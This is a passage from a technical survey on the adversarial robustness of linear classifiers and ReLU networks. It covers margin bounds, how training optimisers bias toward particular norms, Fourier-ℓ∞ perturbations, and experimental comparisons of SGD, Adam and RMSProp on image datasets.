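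Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang proved in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (2022) that the angle can be surprisingly large. They studied the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ training radius, on normally distributed inputs with noiseless labels that depend on only a few coordinates. This classifier minimises the ℓ1 norm, which usually helps find sparse weights. Yet its ordinary error shrinks only as ‖w₀‖₁^(2/3)/n^(1/3) with n training points, up to logarithmic factors, which is no better than the known guarantee for weights that aren't sparse. Other methods that limit the ℓ1 norm reach rates of about 1/√n.

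The reason is overfitting to points near the boundary. If the label depends on one coordinate and there are 1,000 training points, the closest point typically lies about 0.001 from the true boundary, while the largest available radius is of order 0.1. The paper gives the true classifier's margin as order 1/√n, but the smallest absolute value among n normal draws is of order 1/n, which widens the gap. The theorem concerns ordinary error, but it also matters for attacks because robust error is never below ordinary error.

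Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They trained logistic regression on ℓ∞-perturbed inputs, with 1,000 noiseless points, 8,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1. As an ℓ2 penalty goes to zero, the classifier approaches the largest ℓ2 margin on the perturbed data. Keeping some penalty, or stopping early, gave a smaller margin and a lower test error, both with and without an attack. The attacks in their definition of robust error can't move an input along w₀, so they never change the correct label.

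Their analysis of linear regression suggests why. An ℓ2 attacker exploits the part of the learned weights w that is orthogonal to the true weights w₀, so errors in that part do more harm under attack than errors along w₀. A penalty shrinks the orthogonal part faster than it damages the rest. Stopping before the limit can therefore help on new inputs, even though it earlier looked like a failure to reach the predicted classifier.

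### A bound for every classifier of limited norm

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, bounded the robust test error without assuming a particular distribution. Let the attacker use ℓp perturbations of size up to ε, and let ℓp\* be the dual norm, so that 1/p + 1/p\* = 1. Consider all linear classifiers without an offset whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_r ≤ W. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training points, every one of these classifiers satisfies

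robust test error ≤ robust training loss + 2C + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The training loss here is 1 for a score margin of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a score margin of 1, and applies to the worst perturbation of each point. C is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. To compute it, one gives every training point a random sign, finds the classifier whose worst-case score margins match the signs best, and averages the quality of the match over many draws. It satisfies

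C ≤ C₀ + (εW/(2√n)) · max(d^(1/p\*−1/r), 1),

where C₀ is the complexity without an attack.

The second term arises because an attack lowers every score margin by ε‖w‖_p\*, and the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. The remaining factor is the largest dual norm that weights with ‖w‖_r ≤ 1 can have. For ℓ∞ attacks, weights limited only in ℓ2 norm can spread evenly over d pixels and reach an ℓ1 norm of √d, so the factor is 28 for 784 pixels. Limiting the ℓ∞ norm instead gives a factor of 784, and limiting the ℓ1 norm gives 1.

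The factor is 1 for any r from 1 to p\*. In this range ‖w‖_r falls as r rises, so a given classifier satisfies the smallest limit W when r = p\*. This is the argument for penalising the dual norm, which training with the largest radius also minimises.

Awasthi and colleagues also proved a lower bound on C with the same factor, so a better proof can't remove that factor from the complexity. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett had already found matching bounds for ℓ∞ attacks in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018). In their experiments with linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test performance, and the gap grew with the number of input dimensions. But C describes a whole class of classifiers, so a large C doesn't prove that the one training selects will do badly.

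### How sparsity changes the best norm

The limit W also depends on r, and comparing the factors alone ignores this. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore compared ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits on a problem that some true weights w₀ solve robustly. Scale w₀ so that every score margin is at least 1 under attack, and set W to the norm of w₀. For ℓ∞ attacks and classifiers with the largest robust margin, the bound on the robust test error is then proportional to 1/√n times

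- ‖x‖∞·‖w₀‖₁·√(2 log 2d) + ε‖w₀‖₁ with an ℓ1 limit, and
- ‖x‖₂·‖w₀‖₂ + ε‖w₀‖₂·√d with an ℓ2 limit,

plus the same confidence term as before. The norms of x are the largest in the training set.

The inputs and the true weights can each be sparse or dense, which gives four cases. The table gives the values of both expressions for 784 pixels, where every nonzero entry has magnitude 1 and a sparse list has only four nonzero entries.

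| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3,007 + 784ε | 784 + 784ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 15 + 4ε | 56 + 56ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 3,007 + 784ε | 56 + 784ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 56ε |

When the weights and inputs are both dense, the ℓ2 limit is better than the ℓ1 limit by only a logarithmic factor, which matters less as ε grows. When the weights are sparse and the inputs are dense, ℓ1 is better with or without an attack. When the weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, ℓ2 is better, so the dual norm isn't always the right choice. When both are sparse, ℓ2 has the smaller bound without an attack, but ℓ1 has the smaller bound once ε passes about 0.2.

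These numbers give at most a tentative ranking, because an error bound above 1 is uninformative. With the constant of 2 in the published proof, the first term of the bound for the dense case with an ℓ2 limit falls below 1 only after about 2.5 million training points.

The four cases should carry over to frequencies, though this is an inference and not a published result. The unitary Fourier transform preserves both w·x and ℓ2 length, so the table should still hold with Fourier coefficients in place of pixels, Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks in place of ℓ∞ attacks, and the Fourier-ℓ1 norm in place of ℓ1. The constants differ somewhat because the coefficients are complex. Awasthi and colleagues suggested penalising the dual norm for arbitrary perturbation norms but left this to future work. A later bound by Vilucchio and colleagues, which covers any perturbation norm, has an attack term of ε/(2√n) times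 the largest dual norm in the class.

If this is right, the two-layer convolutional network should resist Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on new images better than a fully connected one when the true classifier uses few frequencies. It could do worse when the images consist mostly of a few strong waves but the label depends on a detail a few pixels wide, because detecting that detail requires weights at many frequencies. Even then, it would have the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius on the training points.

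### What adversarial training selects

So far, apart from the logistic regression of Donhauser and colleagues, the attacker has appeared only after training. Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss. With a linear classifier and the exponential loss, each training point then contributes

exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖_p\*).

Tsilivis and colleagues proved what steepest descent in an ℓr norm does with this loss if its steps are infinitely small and some classifier withstands size ε on all the training points. It approaches the largest possible ratio of the smallest score margin under attack to ‖w‖_r. Equivalently, its limit minimises

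‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_p\*

among all w whose ordinary score margins are at least 1. The number λ depends on the data and grows with ε. The optimiser contributes the first norm and the attack contributes the second.

The proof follows the one for ordinary training, where some separator u guarantees that the gradient stays large relative to the loss. The attack adds a term to the gradient, but by duality that term can reduce the guarantee by at most ε‖u‖_p\*, which is how much the attack reduces u's score margins. Since the argument uses only duality, it should also hold for Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training of an ordinary linear classifier would then add a multiple of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm, pulling the classifier toward the solution that the convolutional network reaches without an attack.

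In the example with opposite classes at (10, 1) and (−10, −1), positive weights a and b give both points a score margin of (10 − ε)a + (1 − ε)b under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. Once ε exceeds 1, any weight on the second pixel reduces this margin.

| ε in training | Gradient descent | Its ℓ∞ radius | Sign gradient descent | Its ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | 9.18 | (1, 1) | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | (19, 1) | 9.55 | (1, 1) | 5.5 |
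| Between 1 and 10 | (1, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) | 10 |

Coordinate descent finds (1, 0) at every ε, so all three methods agree when ε is above 1. In general, they are guaranteed to agree only at the largest feasible ε, which is the best robust radius on the data. At that ε, only maximally robust classifiers separate the perturbed points, so the optimiser must converge to one of them. If several classifiers tie for the best radius, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do in the earlier example, they all remain candidates. Above the largest feasible ε, the perturbed data are no longer separable and the loss has a finite minimiser.

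Architecture matters in adversarial training, as it does in ordinary training. Tsilivis and colleagues write the weights of a diagonal network as w = u₊² − u₋², squaring entry by entry. Among the parameters u₊ and u₋ that withstand the attack, those with the smallest Euclidean norm give the w with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues proved only that gradient descent approaches a stationary point of this minimization problem if the loss goes to zero, but they expect it to reach the minimum.

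### Large steps and slow convergence

The proof assumes infinitely small steps only for convenience. An earlier theorem for gradient descent allowed finite steps, but they had to shrink exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice (2026) removed this restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. For logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, they proved that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same limit direction, provided some classifier labels every training point correctly under attack.

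The error in direction shrinks as (log log t)/(log t) after t steps, and a dataset of two points shows that this rate can't be improved in general. For that dataset, the formula gives an error of about 0.19 after a million steps. Adversarial training therefore doesn't avoid the slow convergence of ordinary training.

In ordinary logistic regression, a well-chosen large step size can reduce the loss after T steps from about 1/T to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice proved that no such guarantee can hold for all datasets in adversarial training. For any ε below 2 and any large enough T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss on this dataset rises infinitely often.

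Their dataset is a single input with one coordinate of 2 and a huge number of coordinates smaller than ε. The ideal weight on each small coordinate is zero, but the gradient of the ℓ1 norm doesn't shrink as a weight approaches zero, so the weights keep overshooting it. Together, these overshoots cancel the progress on the large coordinate. The construction rules out a uniform guarantee, but it needs 16T⁴ small coordinates, or 1.6 billion for T = 100, so it doesn't describe a typical image dataset. On any fixed dataset that meets the separability condition, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t.

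### Simulations with few training points

Tsilivis and colleagues tested how much the choice of training method matters on new inputs. They generated data with 512 coordinates and between 64 and 1,024 training points. Dense lists had normally distributed entries, and sparse lists had entries of −1, 0 or 1, with about four nonzero. For each dataset, they estimated the largest feasible ε by running coordinate descent without an attack, then trained with fractions of that value. They compared coordinate descent and gradient descent on w with gradient descent on a diagonal network, and used the distance formula to compute exact robust accuracies on 262,144 new inputs.

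With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few points, their robust generalisation gaps (robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy) differed by more than 20 percentage points, and gradient descent on w did worst. The bounds had predicted a slight advantage for ℓ2 in this case, so they ranked the methods wrongly.

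The other cases fit the bounds better. With sparse true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already generalised better than gradient descent without an attack, and their lead grew when ε was a quarter of its largest feasible value. With dense weights and sparse inputs, gradient descent could still generalise better under attack. Neural networks showed a similar dependence on the optimiser.

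On the dense data, after training at half the largest feasible ε, coordinate descent was more robust than gradient descent but less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

### Exact errors in high dimensions

Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact predictions instead of bounds for normally distributed inputs. They let the number of training points n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, and minimised the loss under attack plus a penalty on the weights. In this limit, three averages determine the robust test error: the overlap of w with the true weights, its squared ℓ2 norm, and its dual norm raised to the power p\*. Solving a small set of equations gives all three without training a classifier. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates agreed with the predictions.

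For ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ1 penalty beat an ℓ2 penalty when n/d was small and ε was large, even when the strength of each penalty was tuned. The advantage came from the boundary error, which went to zero as n/d went to zero with the ℓ1 penalty but not with ℓ2 or ℓ3. This may also explain why the bounds failed on dense data. With few training points, no method finds the true weights accurately, but one that keeps ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ small leaves fewer inputs close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to change their predicted class.

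They also varied r continuously in the penalty sum of |w_p|^r, with n/d = 1. The best r was 2 without an attack and moved smoothly towards 1 as ε increased. Over a range of attack sizes, the best penalty was therefore between the ℓ2 norm and the dual norm.

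## Why the argument is only local for nonlinear networks

A linear classifier has one weight vector, which determines how its score responds to a perturbation at every input. A nonlinear network has no such vector. Its closest counterpart is the gradient g of the score s(x) with respect to the input, and g changes from one input to the next. For a small perturbation, s(x + δ) is approximately s(x) + g·δ, so replacing w by g in the distance formula gives an estimate:

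distance to the boundary ≈ y·s(x) / N\*(g).

For Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, N\*(g) is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients of g.

### What the gradient estimate assumes

In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues prove a version of the robustness lemma for classifiers whose score is exactly linear within some distance ξ of every training point. The linear argument then works separately at each point. The classifier withstands every perturbation of size up to ε, for ε below ξ, if

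yᵢ·s(xᵢ) > ε·N\*(gᵢ)

at every training point i. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so nearly every input has some positive ξ. But ξ may be much smaller than the distance to the boundary, and the lemma then doesn't give the robust radius.

The last step of their proof also assumes that the gradient norm is constant near the data. For a linear classifier, one rescaling sets N\*(w) to 1 for all points. In a nonlinear network, one training point might have a score margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, while another has a score margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 10. The second point is closer to the boundary (0.5 compared with 1), although its score margin is larger. Rescaling the network can't make the two gradient norms equal. If we cap every gradient norm at 1 and maximise the smallest score margin, we get only a lower bound on the best radius, as with several classes.

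A function of one variable shows how badly the estimate can fail. Let the training point be x = 0 with label +1, and let

s(x) = 1 − 0.01x − 100x².

The score at 0 is 1 and the slope is −0.01, so the estimated distance is 100. The score reaches zero at about x = 0.1, so the estimate is a thousand times too large. A ReLU can cause the same failure without smooth curvature. The function 1 − 0.01x − 100·max(0, x − 0.01) is exactly linear within 0.01 of the training point and has the same slope there, but its boundary is at about 0.02.

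The estimate can also be too small. The function 1 − 0.5·tanh(20x) has slope −10 at zero, which gives an estimated distance of 0.1. Its value never falls below 0.5, so no perturbation changes the label.

Faghri and colleagues connect such overestimates to gradient masking, in which a model has almost no gradient near the data but large higher-order derivatives. Penalizing the gradient norm during training can cause this, because training can lower the penalty by making the score flat at the training points and steep nearby, without moving the boundary farther from those points.

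A limit on how fast the gradient changes turns the estimate into a guarantee. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Hr, measured in the dual norm. If the score margin is m and the gradient norm is G, a perturbation of size r lowers the score margin by at most Gr + Hr²/2. The point therefore withstands every perturbation smaller than

2m / (G + √(G² + 2Hm)).

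In the quadratic example, H is 200 and the formula gives the correct distance, 0.1. When H = 0, the formula reduces to the simple estimate m/G, so that estimate is accurate when Hm is much smaller than G². This guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off.

### Training maximises a margin in the parameters

Even with an exact distance formula, we would need to know which network results from training. For linear classifiers, the theorems on implicit bias show that training makes a norm of w small. For nonlinear networks, the corresponding theorems are about the list θ of all the network's parameters.

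These results apply to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying the parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. An L-layer ReLU network without offsets or skip connections is homogeneous, whether it is fully connected or convolutional. The parameter margin of a homogeneous network is its smallest score margin divided by ‖θ‖^L.

*Flavors of Margin* proves that steepest descent in any norm increases a smoothed version of this margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, once the total exponential loss is below 1. The norm of θ is the same one that measures the training steps. With infinitely small steps, the proof for differentiable networks is short:

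1. Let u be the speed of θ. It equals the dual norm of the loss gradient, and the loss falls at the rate u².
2. Because the network is homogeneous, the inner product of θ with the negative loss gradient is L times the sum of the score margins, each weighted by its point's loss. This is at least L·loss·log(1/loss). By duality, it is also at most ‖θ‖·u.
3. It follows that log(1/loss) grows at a relative rate of at least Lu/‖θ‖. Since ‖θ‖^L grows at a relative rate of at most Lu/‖θ‖, the ratio cannot fall.

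A second theorem shows that if the direction of θ converges as training continues, the limit is a stationary point, called a KKT point, of the problem of minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every score margin at least 1. A KKT point may not even be a local minimum.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this result to optimisers with momentum, which average past gradients. One of them, Muon, sets all the singular values of each weight matrix's averaged gradient to 1. The relevant norm for Muon is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

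| Method | Norm of the parameters | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | Homogeneous, including ReLU |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | Homogeneous, including ReLU |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | Homogeneous, including ReLU |
| Gradient descent with momentum | ℓ2 | Smooth homogeneous |
| Signum (sign gradient descent with momentum) | ℓ∞ | Smooth homogeneous |
| Adam without its stability constant | ℓ∞ | Smooth homogeneous |
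| Muon | Largest spectral norm of any weight matrix | Smooth homogeneous |

For the last four methods, Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin and that the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1). "Smooth" excludes ordinary ReLU networks but includes networks whose units output the square of a ReLU. The results would extend to ReLU networks if each unit eventually stayed on or off for each training input. That condition appeared to fail in Gronich and Vardi's experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST digits. They list the implications for adversarial robustness as an open question.

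For a linear classifier, each norm in the table would determine a perturbation norm by duality. This fails for a deeper network because the parameters θ and the input have different lengths and meanings. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm on the parameters measures changes to the parameters, so Adam's bias does not imply that a deep network resists ℓ1 perturbations of its input.

The parameter margin gives a lower bound on an input distance. In a ReLU network, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes the score by at most r times the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so the smallest score margin divided by that product is a guaranteed ℓ2 radius. Muon's norm limits the product most directly, although the theorem for Muon doesn't cover ReLU networks. For two-layer networks and the ℓ2 norm of θ, the same reasoning guarantees a radius at least twice the parameter margin. The true radius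 can be much larger, and the network with the largest parameter margin may not have the largest radius.

### Larger parameter margins with smaller radii

This example uses ten training inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with five in each class. Any two are √2 apart, so no classifier can have an ℓ2 radius above √2/2, about 0.71. The table compares three two-layer ReLU networks, each scaled so that every score margin is 1.

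| Hidden units | Smallest squared parameter length | Parameter margin | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per class, pointing along the sum of its inputs | 8.9 | 0.112 | 0.32 |
| One per input, no offsets | 20 | 0.050 | 0.41 |
| One per input, each with an offset that keeps it off at the other inputs | 44.7 | 0.022 | 0.50 |

The ranking by parameter margin is the reverse of the ranking by radius. Sharing one unit among five inputs saves parameters, but it makes the unit respond to changes in all five directions. An attacker can make a small change in each of the ten directions, and the effects add up. In the third network, only one unit is on at each training input, so small changes in the other nine directions have no effect.

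*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this conflict can arise in training. For inputs of length √d with small inner products between them, it shows that some two-layer ReLU network with at least one unit per training point withstands ℓ2 perturbations of length proportional to √d. But every stationary point of the parameter-norm problem is vulnerable to a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of training points, provided each class has at least a fixed share of them. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal and m is proportional to d, these stationary points are vulnerable to a perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d.

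The perturbation is a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ, subtracted from inputs in the positive class and added to inputs in the negative class. The same vector therefore works on every training point. It also works on every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever the width or starting weights, as long as training fits the data.

This theorem allows at most about d/3 training points, even when they are exactly orthogonal, and it applies only to those points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. The training set can be much larger than d, but must have at least about k·(log d)² points. With high probability, the network that gradient flow approaches classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of length about √(d/k),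 with its sign chosen by class, changes nearly all of those predictions. A network with one unit per cluster withstands perturbations of length √d/8 on nearly all new inputs.

Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the trained ReLU network to a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. That classifier responds to changes along all k centres, and they show that the network does too, despite its nonlinearity. In the ten-point example, the best linear classifier also has an ℓ2 radius of 0.32, so this radius is optimal by the margin ratio, which compares only linear classifiers. The theorems therefore show that the network is "non-robust" in the sense that training fails to use the extra robustness that nonlinearity makes possible, but not that it is less robust than a linear classifier. The proven gap also requires many clusters,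 because √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d when k is small.

Both theorems describe only the stationary points, not the course of training. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent throughout training on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, and proves that soon after training starts, the weights of hidden units become averages of several cluster centres, as in the first network in the table.

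### A different activation reverses the result

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and the training method but changed the activation. In their network, a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v contributes

v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p − 1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. With a larger p, the unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

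The network remains homogeneous with L = 2 for every p, so gradient flow still favours a small parameter length, but p changes which network has the smaller parameters. For the ten orthogonal inputs, a unit shared by five inputs points 63 degrees away from each of them, and a larger p reduces its response at that angle. The shared units then need larger weights to keep every score margin at 1.

| p | Squared length, one unit per class | Squared length, one unit per input | ℓ2 radius, one unit per class | ℓ2 radius, one unit per input |
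|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

At p = 3, the network with one unit per input has both the smaller parameters and the largest radius of any possible classifier. It is robust because, when p is 2 or more, spreading a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length over several directions produces no more response than putting it all into one. With p = 1, an attacker gains by spreading the perturbation over all the inputs of the opposite class, because the small responses add up.

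Min and Vidal proved that for K clusters the critical ℓ2 radius is about 1/√K for the network with shared units and about √2/2 for the network with one unit per cluster and p ≥ 2. They only conjectured which network training reaches: gradient flow from small starting weights should reach the shared units when p = 1 and the separate units when p is at least 3 but not too large. As support, they analysed the early phase of training on the exact cluster centres. When p = 1, units whose weights already point close to the class average stay close to it. When p is 3 or more, the individual centres attract units and the average does not.

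*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies data from Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of equal length. It characterises the largest ℓ2 attack that any classifier can withstand while remaining accurate. It also proves that gradient flow on a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU activation converges to a classifier that reaches this limit, without training on perturbed inputs. The implicit bias of gradient flow can therefore lead to poor or optimal robustness on the same kind of data, depending on the activation.

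### Slow progress even when the two margins agree

Smorodinsky and colleagues trained a two-unit ReLU network to separate −1 from 1. Parameter margin and input distance don't conflict in this network, because its only stationary direction puts the boundary at 0, the best position. Gradient descent still moves the boundary there slowly, for a reason that follows from the formula for the boundary.

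Let the network compute max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂). After enough training, each unit is on at only one of the two training points, and the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Each update now changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and changes w₂ and b₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay fixed. As the updates to the two units become equal in size, the numerator b₂ − b₁ approaches half the sum of these fixed quantities, which is almost never zero. The boundary therefore moves back toward 0 only because w₁ − w₂ grows logarithmically.

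In a nonlinear network, the offsets could in principle have moved the boundary to the right place while the weights were still small, so it was not obvious that slow weight growth would also slow the boundary's movement.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also give a bound for finite training. Suppose the offsets start at zero, w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, and w₂ starts between −0.5 and 0. With a step size η of at most 0.3, the distance of the boundary from 0 after t ≥ 7/η steps is at least

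1/(25 + 5·log(1 + 4ηt)).

With η = 0.3 and a million steps, this guarantees only that the radius falls short of the best one by at least about 0.01. The theorem rules out fast convergence to the exact optimum, but a network could still reach a nearly optimal radius in practice.

### What a Fourier theorem for ReLU networks would require

Part of the Fourier argument carries over to a two-layer convolutional network with a ReLU between its layers. The calculation below is inferred from the linear proof, and isn't a theorem in either founding paper. It assumes circular convolution with the factor 1/√d and no offsets.

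At a given input x, the ReLU switches off some positions in the output of the convolution. Let vₓ be the final weights v with zeros at those positions. Close to x, the network is linear, and its gradient has Fourier coefficients of magnitude

|ĝ[k]| = |f̂[k]| · |v̂ₓ[k]|,

where f is the filter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most ‖f‖₂·‖vₓ‖₂. Switching off positions can't make v longer, so this is at most half the squared length of all the parameters, whatever x is. A perturbation therefore changes the score by at most its Fourier-ℓ∞ norm times ½‖θ‖₂². It follows that

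Fourier-ℓ∞ radius ≥ 2 · (smallest score margin)/‖θ‖₂².

The bound also holds for several filters of any width, because their contributions add. It limits the gradient everywhere, so the gradient doesn't have to be constant between the input and the boundary. Increasing the parameter margin therefore raises a guaranteed Fourier-ℓ∞ radius in ReLU networks too.

The optimality claim doesn't carry over to the ReLU network. In the linear network, the smallest squared parameter length that produces w is exactly twice the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w, so the same classifier has both the largest parameter margin and the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. In the ReLU network, the bound holds in only one direction, so a network with larger parameters might be more robust.

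The linear training proof also fails, because it treats each frequency separately. Suppose the final weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), which contain only frequency 0, with a coefficient of 2. If the ReLU switches off the last two positions, the remaining weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), whose coefficients have magnitudes 1, 0.71, 0 and 0.71. The ReLU switches off different positions for different training images, so the update at one frequency depends on the weights at others.

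Extending the maximal-robustness result would require showing that training reaches a large parameter margin, not just a stationary point. Vanishing weight decay may help. Faghri and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and co-authors that extends the result on vanishing penalties to a family of models that includes fully connected ReLU networks. It would also be necessary to show that the network with the largest parameter margin has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius close to the best available. The clustered-data theorems refute the corresponding statement for ℓ2 perturbations of fully connected ReLU networks, so a Fourier version would probably need conditions on the data or the activation. A claim of fragility would also need an upper bound on the radius, which a small parameter margin doesn't supply.

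## What measurements on image networks show

Testing the prediction on image networks requires training a convolutional and a non-convolutional network in the same way, then measuring how large a perturbation each withstands in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm and in at least one spatial norm. The experiments described here, from 2020 to 2024, each do only part of this.

### Fourier attacks on CIFAR-10 networks

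Faghri and colleagues ran their Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist perturbations. Their list has ten networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, nine entries for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks (one network appears twice), six trained to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise, and one with ordinary training. For each network, they raised ε in steps of 0.5/255 up to 8/255 and recorded the largest ε at which accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was at most one percentage point below accuracy on unaltered images.

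This criterion is close to the robust radius, except that it uses test images and lets one image in a hundred fail. By this measure, the networks trained for corruptions did about as well as the adversarially trained ones. That fits the idea that Fourier robustness comes from something all the networks share, such as convolution. But the criterion depends only on the most vulnerable images, so two networks can lose their first percentage point of accuracy at the same ε and lose the rest at very different rates. The tested values of ε are also coarsely spaced. The next value above 1/255, for example, is 50 per cent higher.

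At ε = 20/255, every network's accuracy was almost zero. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that convolutional networks should do well against this attack, because a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 20/255 allows large perturbations. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 4.35, whereas Ma and colleagues needed only 0.3 to bring an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network down to 16 per cent accuracy. The theory predicts the largest Fourier radius available to a linear classifier, which may still be small.

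The attack can also be confined to a band of frequencies. In their examples against the ordinarily trained network, Faghri and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for high frequencies and 50/255 for low ones, because smaller low-frequency attacks failed. Further examples, some against adversarially trained networks, use 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones. These values are settings that produced successful examples, not measured radii, and part of the difference may come from the sizes of the bands. Against a linear classifier, a band with fewer coefficients needs a larger ε even if the classifier is equally sensitive to every wave. If the high band had nine times as many coefficients as the low one, limits of 15/255 and 45/255 would allow perturbations of the same ℓ2 length.

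The main weakness of this evaluation is that it has no non-convolutional control. If a fully connected network had the same Fourier radius, convolution could not explain that radius. The networks also all use narrow filters, which the theorem doesn't cover. For both reasons, the evaluation illustrates the attack but doesn't test the prediction.

In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Faghri and colleagues tested on a deep network the result that a linear classifier becomes maximally robust when the right norm is penalised and the strength of the penalty approaches zero. They trained a 28-layer convolutional network with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and varied the strength of the penalty. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks got worse as the penalty became weaker, the opposite of the linear result. They suggest that a larger network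 and longer training might restore the linear pattern. The TRADES penalty is also not a norm of the weights, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying linear results to deep networks.

### The same network trained by three optimisers

Ma and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training method. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of images, with Adam and RMSProp. RMSProp scales each weight's steps as Adam does but doesn't average past gradients. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and an 18-layer one on five datasets of colour images. For each method, they searched over learning rates, kept the model with the best validation accuracy, and averaged three runs. The table gives the percentage of test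 images classified correctly on two of the seven datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset and perturbation | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with variance 0.007 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack of size 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
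| Imagenette, none | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Imagenette, Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 | 67.2 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| Imagenette, ℓ2 attack of size 1 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Imagenette, ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

On unaltered images, the three methods differed in accuracy by no more than about three points on every dataset. On perturbed images, SGD was usually much more accurate, though not always under the weakest attacks. On CIFAR-100, for example, RMSProp had 28.9 per cent accuracy and SGD 28.5 under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1. When Ma and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the networks became less robust overall, but SGD kept most of its lead.

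The table gives the linear prediction for comparison with this order. It compares gradient descent with sign gradient descent, the usual simplified model of Adam and RMSProp, on linear classifiers trained on x and its negative, where x is the typical Gaussian input with 100 coordinates from the earlier example.

| Method | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 37 | 10 | 1.25 |
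| Sign gradient descent | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |

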